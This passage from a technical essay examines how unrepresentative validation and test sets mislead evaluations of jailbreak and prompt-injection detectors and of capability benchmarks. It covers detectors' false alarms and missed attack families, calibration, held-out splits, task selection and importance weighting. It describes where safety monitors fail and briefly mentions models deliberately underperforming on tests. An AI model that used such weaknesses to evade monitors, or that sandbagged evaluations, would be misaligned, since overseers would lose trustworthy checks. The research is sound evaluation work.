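The false-positive rates on ToxicChat were as follows.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
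|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

If Dolly prompts and user prompts were interchangeable, a measured rate would exceed about 9% by chance only one time in twenty, but 16 of the 20 rates did. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the 5% target.

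When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the small sample size did not cause the Dolly threshold's high false-positive rate. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

The rates were high partly because MTK and the linear probe had other Dolly prompts in their reference or training data, so they gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores. But windowed perplexity uses no such data, and its rates were still 12% to 17%, so Dolly prompts must also differ from user prompts in ways unrelated to the detectors' training.

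Setting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead brought MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also lowered MTK's average detection rate across twelve families of jailbreaks, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of MTK's apparent success had depended on a threshold that also flagged many ordinary users' prompts.

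For HiddenDetect on Mistral, by contrast, the threshold set on Dolly was too strict for user prompts, and recalibrating it raised the average detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%.

### High AUC, few detections

Recalibration also exposed families of attacks that MTK ranked well but rarely caught:

| Attack family and model | AUC | Detection rate at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a suffix to a request), Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
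| SAA, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Zulu (translates the request), Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates), Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |

Like the subtle attacks in the earlier AUC example, a family can outscore most harmless prompts and still fall just below the threshold.

Most SAA attacks on Llama-2 scored between two nearby alarm thresholds. MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. An unrepresentative validation set that shifts the false-positive rate by about two percentage points could therefore determine whether a detector appears to catch nearly all attacks in a family or very few.

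The problem extended beyond MTK. Excluding the perplexity detector, 11 of the 16 combinations of language model and detector had at least one sizeable family with an AUC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, none of the 16 caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

### Do samples of real traffic solve the problem?

Users of different services send different prompts, so a threshold set on harmless prompts from one service can flag a different share of those from another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the thresholds of seven detectors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. At the same thresholds, the detectors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a similarly filtered sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

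Classifiers needed higher thresholds to flag only 1% of prompts on LMSYS than on WildChat, and they missed more attacks with those higher thresholds. Karne counted misses among 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. Qwen3Guard missed 245 of them with the WildChat threshold and 330 with the LMSYS threshold.

For Anthropic, WildChat prompts caused the opposite error, an overestimate of the false-positive rate in production. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a classifier whose threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. In production it refused 0.038% of traffic, and its false-positive rate may have been even lower because some of those refusals may have been correct. An older system with the same target refused 0.073%. WildChat may contain more prompts that resemble attacks than Anthropic's own traffic does.

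A single false-positive rate can also hide large differences between kinds of harmless prompts. The classifiers in Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in the harder GPQA. A validation set with few advanced chemistry questions would therefore give little idea of how often such a classifier would flag a working chemist's harmless prompts.

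Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found an even larger difference. They built activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose each probe's threshold on a validation set drawn from different traffic than the test set. In choosing thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. One probe flagged only 1.1% of short, ordinary prompts in the test, but 82% of harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The validation set had no prompts of that length. Another design, which they selected for further work, flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones, so the increase in false alarms depends on the detector as well as the sample.

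### Thresholds kept fixed across datasets

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors. Biswas set the thresholds to give 1% false alarms on 399 harmless prompts from the deepset dataset, then kept them fixed on other data, including emails and tables from BIPIA with an instruction added at the end. Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless inputs flagged.

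| Test data | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset prompts | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Documents, some with scams or misinformation added | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| Documents, some with instructions that change the output, such as encoding it | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
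| Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | none to miss / 46.0% | none to miss / 19.2% | none to miss / 13.0% |

The false-positive rates in the first row are 1.0% because Biswas used those same prompts to set the thresholds. Elsewhere they range from 1.3% to 46.0%, and the share of attacks missed ranges from 1.0% to 96.7%.

The miss rate and false alarm rate in each cell have to be read together. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 1% of jailbreaks but flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts in that dataset. A threshold that produced 1% false alarms there would probably have missed more jailbreaks.

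Recalibrating the threshold can't fix every detector. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.444 on the documents with scams or misinformation, so it tended to score attacks lower than harmless documents. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but catch even fewer attacks.

Biswas also shows how a common summary of score quality can hide poor scores on attacks. A detector's scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the inputs it scores near 0.9 are attacks. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups inputs into bins by score and finds the gap between the average score and the share of attacks in each bin. It then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin.

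This error was only 0.062 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 on the documents with scams or misinformation. On the attacks alone it was 0.907, because the detector gave them an average score of about 0.09 when the correct answer was 1. The error over all 838 documents was low because only 60 contained attacks. The other 778 were harmless, mostly received correctly low scores, and shared bins with the low-scoring attacks.

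A detector that scored every document zero would miss all 60 attacks, but its pooled error would be 60/838, or 0.072, which is hardly worse than 0.062. With ten times as many harmless documents, the same detector's pooled error would fall below 0.008.

The error of 0.907 on attacks alone can also mislead. A detector that gave every document a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated by the usual definition, but its error on attacks alone would be 0.928. The attack-only error therefore measures how low the attacks score, and a detector can still catch low-scoring attacks if its threshold is low enough. The threshold here was 0.004, so the detector caught 78% of the attacks.

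### False alarms when attacks are rare

Take the earlier example of one million prompts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the linear probe on Llama-3 caught 41.6% of attacks with its threshold set for 1% false alarms and 68.3% with it set for 5%. If the false-positive rates were exactly 1% and 5%, the results would be:

| | 1% false-positive rate | 5% false-positive rate |
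|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 416 | 683 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 4.0% | 1.3% |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% catches 267 more harmful prompts but adds 39,960 false alarms, or about 150 for each extra catch. If an operator planned for 1% and an unrepresentative validation set led to 5%, reviewers would face about 50,600 alarms instead of 10,400. At the 5% rate, only 2% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every harmful prompt.

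A random split of a typical dataset does not reveal this, because attacks make up so much of the data. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 93% of the same probe's alarms would be genuine at the 5% rate. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found a similar contrast when GPT-4.1 judged whether model outputs contained hidden intentions, such as manipulation. The share of genuine alarms was high when hidden intentions were common but fell sharply when they appeared in 5% of the outputs.

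In general, if a share p of the traffic is harmful, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The mix of harmless cases affects the share of alarms that are genuine because it changes the false positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues calculated this share for a detector of hijacked agents with an AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of the detector's alarms would be genuine. When they changed only the proportion of difficult harmless sessions, the share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

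### When a kind of harmless input is missing

Even a nearly perfect AUC can be misleading if the harmless sample leaves out a whole kind of input. The detector in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* had an AUC of 0.998 for distinguishing screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones. The clean screenshots had no added banners, so the detector might have learned to flag any added banner, whether or not it was malicious.

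To check this, the researchers added harmless banners to the same screenshots, in the same position, font and colour, and scored them with the same detector. They also added a plain coloured rectangle.

| Banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
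| Rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The detector separated banners of scrambled text from clean screenshots as well as it separated real attacks, but it could not tell scrambled banners from malicious ones. A threshold that gave few false alarms on clean screenshots would therefore flag most screenshots with a text banner, whether or not the banner was malicious. Distant unlinked pairs similarly inflate AUCs in link prediction because they are too easy to recognize as negatives.

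The detector may still have learned something about meaning, since it ranked malicious instructions above harmless ones more often than not. But the evidence is weak, with only 20 malicious banners in the test set and five different harmless instructions. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.489 is 0.327 to 0.647, which is consistent with a modest ability to tell attacks from scrambled text.

As a second control, the researchers trained a simple classifier without activations to detect attacks hidden in a page's text or in a tool's output. It used four numbers: the step in the task, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. It had an AUC of 1.000 on both kinds of attack, while the activation probes had 0.705 and 0.771.

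The classifier scored perfectly because the way the researchers built the data made the difference in length zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attack. It would be useless in practice, since an operator has no clean version to compare with, but its score shows that the two classes in this test can be separated without recognising a malicious instruction.

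## Does the same error arise in capability evaluations?

Yes, but it usually arises when people choose the tasks, not when they split the data, because the evaluator normally runs a finished model on a set of tasks without training anything. The covariance formula still applies, with A(x) as the chance that the model completes task x and π(x) as the chance that x gets into the benchmark. The benchmark overstates the model's ability if it over-represents tasks the model is good at.

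Random splits also appear when benchmark publishers divide their tasks into public and private sets. Researchers who predict a model's full score from a few tasks use them too, often checking their predictions on randomly chosen models.

### Private and rebuilt test sets

A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models without post-training) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking.

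A private set drawn at random from the same pool of tasks guards against this, because a model can't memorise tasks it has never seen. But it has the same skew as the public set. Suppose a program can check half of the tasks a company wants done, and the other half need human judgment. A model completes 80% of the checkable tasks and 40% of the others, or 60% overall. If nine tenths of the benchmark's tasks are checkable, the model will score about 76% on both the public and private sets, 16 points higher than its success rate on the company's tasks.

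Rebuilding a test by imitating the original has the same limit. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set written to resemble it. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had overfitted to the old ones. However, a model that does equally well on both sets could still be poor at other kinds of maths problems.

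The ARC Prize Foundation has tried both matching and mismatched private sets. Its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require working out a rule from a few example grids. The foundation calibrated the public and private evaluation sets to be comparable, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that it reports top scores only on unpublished tasks. The solver in Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.1% on the public evaluation set and 72.9% on the 120 semi-private tasks. That difference could easily be chance, since the standard error on 120 tasks is about four points. A data-retention rule also lowered the solver's accuracy in the semi-private run.

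*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that a private test set is no longer safe if it matches the public one. A developer can have a model generate similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these tasks, the private set contains little that is new to the model, even if nobody leaked it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but weaker evidence that anyone trained it on similar tasks.

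ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are deliberately harder and have few mechanics in common with the public ones. The foundation never puts public scores on its official leaderboard, and it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. When coding agents scored close to the maximum on the public games in July 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) therefore treated this as saturation of the public set only.

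This design is close to a sampling-aware split, but the private games are harder, so a lower score on them doesn't measure memorisation. The public and private games also come from the same studio and follow the same rules. For example, no game uses words or numbers, and at least two of the ten people who tried each game had to finish it on their first encounter. Both sets may therefore share features that other unfamiliar tasks lack.

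*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has three sets of tasks, which could separate the effect of memorisation from that of a difference in tasks. It contains 731 public programming tasks from 11 open-source projects, 858 held-out tasks that mirror the public set but come from 12 other projects, and 276 tasks from startups' private code. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startups' tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more of the public tasks (42.7%) but fewer of the startups' tasks (9.1%).

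Newer models have replaced both, but the gap is still instructive. Its cause is unclear because Deng and colleagues saved the held-out tasks for later and published no results on them. If GPT-5 had also solved about 42% of the held-out tasks, memorisation of the public tasks could not explain the gap, and the startups' code would have to be harder in some way.

### Predicting a score from a few tasks

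Running a model on every task in a large benchmark takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the full score from a small sample of tasks. They learn how the sample relates to the full score from older models that have already been run on every task. To test a prediction method, they hide the full scores of some of these models and try to predict them. If they choose the hidden models at random, those models are about as strong as the rest. But people often need a prediction for a new model that is stronger than all the old ones.

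Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much this matters. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In a random split, they used three quarters of the models to predict the scores of the rest. In a harder split, they used the weakest half to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. Each method used a new model's results on only 50 tasks, except in a follow-up with larger samples. The table gives the average error of five methods in percentage points.

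| Method | Random models | Strongest models | Strongest models, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score on random tasks | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random tasks | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT (estimates task difficulty and model ability) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW (corrects its own predictions) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

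The method that did best in the random split had nearly three times the error of the simple mean when the new models were the strongest ones. Running four times as many tasks reduced its error very little but cut the simple mean's error by more than half. The simple mean has about the same error in both splits because it doesn't use the older models.

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat the simple mean on average in the harder split. It uses the older models to predict how the new model will do on each task. If the new model has run n of the benchmark's N tasks, chosen at random, the estimate is

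mean score on the n tasks + ((N − n)/N) × (mean prediction for the other tasks − mean prediction for the n tasks)

Suppose a model gets 60% on a sample of 50 out of 1,000 tasks, and its predicted scores average 60% on those tasks but 55% on the rest. The sampled tasks were apparently a little easier than the rest, so AIPW lowers the estimate to about 55%. If the predictions are the same for every task, AIPW makes no correction and the estimate is the simple mean. AIPW's advantage over the simple mean is modest. Its error was 30% lower in the random split but only 13% lower in the harder one.

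Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) later reported a similar result in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. Their better methods for choosing tasks and fitting the regression gave smaller errors in most ordinary tests. But when they predicted the top 30% of models from weaker ones, all of these methods except AIPW did worse than the simple mean.

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic results in *BayesAME*. They treated the ten best models on each of seven benchmarks as new, removed the next 20% to leave a gap, and learned from the remaining weaker models. Their own method and a Bayesian version of AIPW still beat the simple mean.

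A form of AIPW did well in all of the studies, so they disagree less than it seems. BayesAME also reverts to picking tasks at random when too many tasks have identical results across the older models. The studies mainly disagree about whether choosing tasks carefully helps. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that it does if there are many older models, or if the scores record the probability a model assigned to the right answer and not just whether it answered correctly.

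Even a perfect prediction would only give the score on the full benchmark, including any error from the way its makers chose the tasks.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Benchmark makers like tasks that a program can grade, and AI developers like to train on them for the same reason, so a positive covariance is likely. In the company example, suppose each checkable task has a 0.09 chance of getting into the benchmark and each other task has a 0.01 chance. The covariance is then 0.008, and dividing it by the average chance of 0.05 gives 0.16, which is the error of 16 points.

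Agent benchmarks, which test models on tasks with many steps, have an unusual mix of tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to US occupations. Computing and mathematics dominated, although they account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, even though most work in both fields is digital. The researchers attribute this imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark makers favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results.

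The best evidence that models do better on the kinds of task this mix favours comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent can complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and "cleaner" than most paid work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

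Time horizons also vary by subject. According to METR (2026), they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Developers can train on anything a program can grade, according to the same note, so it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only two kinds of judgment, but they are in the expected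 direction.

An evaluation can overstate how capable models are and still measure their rate of progress correctly. If easily graded tasks make every model's time horizon look ten times too long, the measured horizon still doubles at the same rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but could not rule out slower progress on the full range of software engineering work.

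Selection also affects METR's human times. METR averages only the successful attempts at a task, so people who worked for hours and then failed don't count, and the task can look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, which raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects an error in the other direction, because its testers knew less about each task than someone who does it for work, and so probably took longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

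### Tasks that current models fail

Benchmark makers also look for tasks that current models can't do. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that a task no longer distinguishes between the best models once they can all complete it. METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, and acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias.

Suppose the benchmark makers in the company example run the model on 100 candidate tasks, and it completes 76 and fails 24. If they throw out half of the tasks it completed, its score on the rest is 38 out of 62, or 61%. This is close to the true 60%, but only because two errors cancel. If they throw out three quarters of the completed tasks, the score is 44%, and if they throw out all of them, it is zero. In the last two cases the covariance is negative, because the tasks the model can do are less likely to get into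 the benchmark than the tasks it can't.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a particularly strict filter. Contributors could submit a question for review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for experts to review, and the exam included 2,500 of them. The filter therefore partly caused those models' low scores.

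A filter also lowers the scores of models that were not used to create it, as *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) shows for questions about Taiwan. The study held out each of seven models in turn, kept only the questions that at least one of the other six got wrong, and tested the held-out model on those. Gemma-4-31B scored 73.9% on all 2,665 questions but 61.3% on the 1,633 selected using the other six models, which implies that it got about 94% of the discarded questions right. Selection lowered the models' scores by roughly 8 to 16 points but did not change their order, so a filtered benchmark can still be good for ranking models.

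Filtering test questions against one model may have less effect on other models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) studied legal multiple-choice questions that a developer had filtered until one model, shown only the answer options, could do no better than guess. Under the same condition, two of eleven other models still scored higher than their bias towards certain option positions could explain.

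Selecting failures can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose a model has an even chance of completing each of 100 tasks, and the benchmark makers keep the 50 it happens to fail. If they run the same model on those 50 again, its score will rise from zero to about 50%, although its ability hasn't changed.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) found this effect, known as regression to the mean, in a small model trained on problems it had set itself. After the first round of training, the model seemed to improve on an exam whose questions had been chosen using its earlier answers. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points on the items the original model had got right and rose by 4 points on those it had got wrong. The second group was much larger, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

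Selecting only the questions a model fails also raises the share with a wrong answer key, because good models tend to fail those questions. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and a model gets 90% of the sound questions right and none of the flawed ones. It fails 95 sound questions and 50 flawed ones. A benchmark made only of its failures would be about 34% flawed, unless reviewers caught the mistakes.

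For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked several physics benchmarks and found that errors in the questions and grading made models look substantially worse than they were. One benchmark had a reported score of 32.3%, but GPT-5.6-Sol averaged over 87% on part of it after the experts excluded faulty items. The two figures cover different questions, and nobody has measured a corrected score for the whole benchmark, so the size of the error is uncertain.

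### When a low score is the unsafe error

For an attack detector, a score that is too high is the unsafe error, because operators will rely on the detector to stop attacks that it misses. For a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, the unsafe error is a score that is too low, because it could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. A score that is too high could lead to unnecessary restrictions, which are a burden but usually easier to undo.

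Choosing tasks that are easy to grade therefore tends to err on the side of caution here, while choosing tasks that current models fail errs on the unsafe side. Developers already allow for some error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes testing models on proxy tasks with a safety buffer, so that developers are warned before a model reaches the dangerous level. Developers express these buffers in computing power or months of progress, but if one were equivalent to ten points on a test, a drop like Gemma's 12.6 points would use it up.

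*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds, because better prompts or tools might bring out abilities that the evaluators missed. This is sensible for the tasks in the test, but a score on easily graded proxies could overstate what the model can do in a real attack if the real work is messier.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using enough scenarios to sample the important possibilities, such as different weapons and attacker skill levels. It also recommends checking whether a model is deliberately underperforming, a problem that no choice of tasks can fix.

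Coverage matters more in a capability evaluation than it does for an average score. Suppose there are ten ways to carry out an attack, and evaluators test nine of them. The model succeeds 5% of the time with each of those nine, but 90% of the time with the tenth. The measured average is 5% and the true average is 13.5%, an error of only 8.5 points, but an attacker can choose the tenth method and succeed 90% of the time.

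## How should a test set be built when the unseen cases are not a random sample?

The best method depends on what the developer knows about how the cases were collected. If they know each case's chance of being collected, they can weight the test items to correct for the non-random sampling. If they know only each case's source, attack type or date, they can hold out whole groups. If they know neither, they can report results under a range of assumptions. A random sample of the traffic the classifier will receive is better than any of these, but harmful prompts are so rare in real traffic that labelling enough of them is expensive.

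### Weighting by the chance of collection

Importance weighting can correct a classifier's measured accuracy in the same way as the average donation in Zadrozny's charity records. If A_i is 1 when the classifier gets item i right and 0 when it doesn't, and π_i is the item's chance of collection, the estimated accuracy is

Σ(A_i / π_i) / Σ(1 / π_i)

In the earlier example, the process collects role-play attacks with probability 0.8 and encoded ones with probability 0.2, so 1,000 collected attacks include about 800 role-play attacks and 200 encoded ones. The detector catches 760 of the role-play attacks and 100 of the encoded ones, or 86% overall. Weighting each attack by the inverse of its collection probability (1/0.8 = 1.25 for role-play and 1/0.2 = 5 for encoded) gives (760 × 1.25 + 100 × 5) / (800 × 1.25 + 200 × 5) = 1,450 / 2,000, or 72.5%, which is the population figure.

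The correction costs precision, because a few heavily weighted items determine much of the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is an item's weight. Here it is 2,000² / 6,250 = 640, so the 1,000 weighted attacks carry about as much information as 640 drawn at random from the population. (This rule of thumb ignores the detector's results. They vary most on the heavily weighted encoded attacks, so the true equivalent is closer to 490.)

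If the process selected encoded attacks with probability 0.008, the 1,000 items would include only about ten encoded attacks, and the effective sample size would be 39. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) warns that weighting may fail when the effective sample size is small, and recommends using fewer features to raise it. Developers can also weight the errors in cross-validation, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes as a way to choose between models when the inputs will change.

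Weighting can't correct for cases that have no chance of being collected. Suppose a tenth of all attacks unfold over several messages, the collection process never records them, and the detector catches 20% of them. It still catches 72.5% of the rest, so its true detection rate is 67.25%. The weighted estimate stays at 72.5% however much data the developer collects, because no test item represents the missing attacks. A developer who knew that a tenth were missing could say only that the true rate lies between about 65% and 75%.

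Medical researchers have the same problem when they apply a trial's results to patients who could not have joined it. Dahabreh et al. (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, note that weighting gives the wrong answer in this case, even in large samples, and that the alternatives depend on extrapolating from participants to non-participants. They suggest checking whether the weights add up to the number of people they are supposed to represent. In the example, the weights add up to 2,000, but the population would contain about 2,222 attacks. This check requires a count of the population, which nobody has for jailbreaks.

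Developers of safety classifiers rarely know how likely each case was to be collected. Piet and colleagues sampled a jailbreak archive by net votes, so they could weight their sample to represent the archive but not attacks that nobody posted.

### Which groups to hold out

When developers know only which groups the cases belong to, they can leave a whole group out of training and test on it. The choice of group determines what kind of future cases the test represents.

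| Group held out | Future it imitates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | Use on a new service or type of document | Format, topic and labelling rules all change at once |
| Attack family | A new attack technique | Similar families may remain in training |
| Date | Later prompts, collected in the same way | Prompts that the process always misses are still missing |

Hawkins and colleagues found that their detector caught nearly all attacks of three held-out types, but all three were forms of "privilege escalation", so the training data still included closely related attacks. They concluded that the more a jailbreak's strategy differs from the others, the less likely a detector is to catch it. To simulate a truly new technique, a developer would have to hold out the whole privilege-escalation group.

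The harmless cases should be split with the same care. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) held out one of seven attack families at a time, along with the harmless sessions from the same computers, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognising the computer.

Real traffic will contain familiar attacks as well as new ones, so the kernel-level study is only partly right to call performance on held-out families the number relevant to deployment. If a detector catches 95% of attacks from familiar families and 60% from new ones, and a quarter of future attacks are new, it will catch about 86% overall. To estimate that overall rate, a developer needs both detection rates and a guess at what share of attacks will be new.

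Holding out a family may not make it new to a pretrained language model. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which tests detectors of attacks on websites, points out that providers do not fully document their models' pretraining data. If researchers use harmless traffic to set the threshold, such a model also makes the same decisions whichever family they hold out. The test is stricter for a detector trained from labelled examples, because its training data excludes the held-out family.

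In a split by date, the gap between training and test data should match the time the developer will leave between retrainings. Piet and colleagues' detector got worse over nine months without retraining, but a version that was continually retrained on its own labels did as well as one trained on correct labels throughout. The nine-month result would therefore be too pessimistic for a detector that is regularly retrained.

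### Reporting a range

If the collection process is unknown, a developer can test under several assumed processes and report all the results, as Bi and colleagues did for networks by varying β. In the two-type example, let p be the share of encoded attacks in the target population. The first detector catches (95 − 45p)% of all attacks, which is 86% if p is 0.2 and 59% if p is 0.8. The rival detector catches 85% of role-play attacks and 75% of encoded ones, or (85 − 10p)% of all attacks.

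The two formulas are equal when p is about 0.29. The rival is better if encoded attacks make up more than about 29% of the total, so a developer can choose between the detectors without knowing the exact mix.

This method covers only the differences that someone thinks to vary. The range in the example doesn't include the effect of attack types that are absent from the data.

### Labelling a random sample of traffic

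A probability sample avoids these guesses. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a sample in which every member of the population has a positive chance of selection, and the researcher knows that chance for at least the members selected. The simplest kind gives every prompt in a service's traffic the same chance.

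A random sample measures the false-positive rate with little human checking, because nearly all traffic is harmless. With 10,000 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, and people need to check only the roughly 100 prompts that the classifier flags.

Measuring the detection rate takes many more labelled prompts. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, a random sample needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful prompt. If a detector catches 74% of harmful prompts, estimating that rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes 77 harmful prompts, which means labelling about 77,000 random prompts.

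Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed by sampling a larger share of the suspicious prompts. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. A broad screen, such as several older detectors with low thresholds, picks out 20,000 prompts, including 900 of the harmful ones. The detector under test catches 80% of those 900 and 20% of the other 100, so it catches 74% of harmful prompts overall.

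With the labels divided most efficiently, a standard error of five points now takes about 28,000 labels instead of 77,000. About 5,700 go to the screened prompts and 22,300 to the rest. Each labelled prompt gets an importance weight of about 3.5 in the screened group and 44 in the rest, and this time the developer knows the selection chances exactly.

Most of the remaining cost comes from searching for harmful prompts among those the screen did not flag. The developer would expect to find only two or three in the 22,300 labelled from that group, so the estimate would still be imprecise. But a developer who skipped the group would measure 80% instead of 74%.

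*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that people judged only 27 (2.7%) of 1,000 posts drawn uniformly at random from the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. A detection rate measured on 27 posts can have a standard error of nearly ten percentage points. Bluesky's moderation had flagged only 0.6% of the sample, so labelling only flagged posts would have missed most of the unsafe ones. The researchers added separate sets of posts that the platform had flagged, posts it had missed, and posts from verified organisations, which are rarely harmful.

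A test set drawn from production traffic is not necessarily a random sample of it. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) built a moderation test from a real safety workload, but 934 of the test's 1,500 items are risky, and the paper says this mix doesn't reflect natural traffic. OpenAI gives a similar warning about the deliberately difficult prompts it used to test its GPT-Live voice models.

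### How developers have used production traffic

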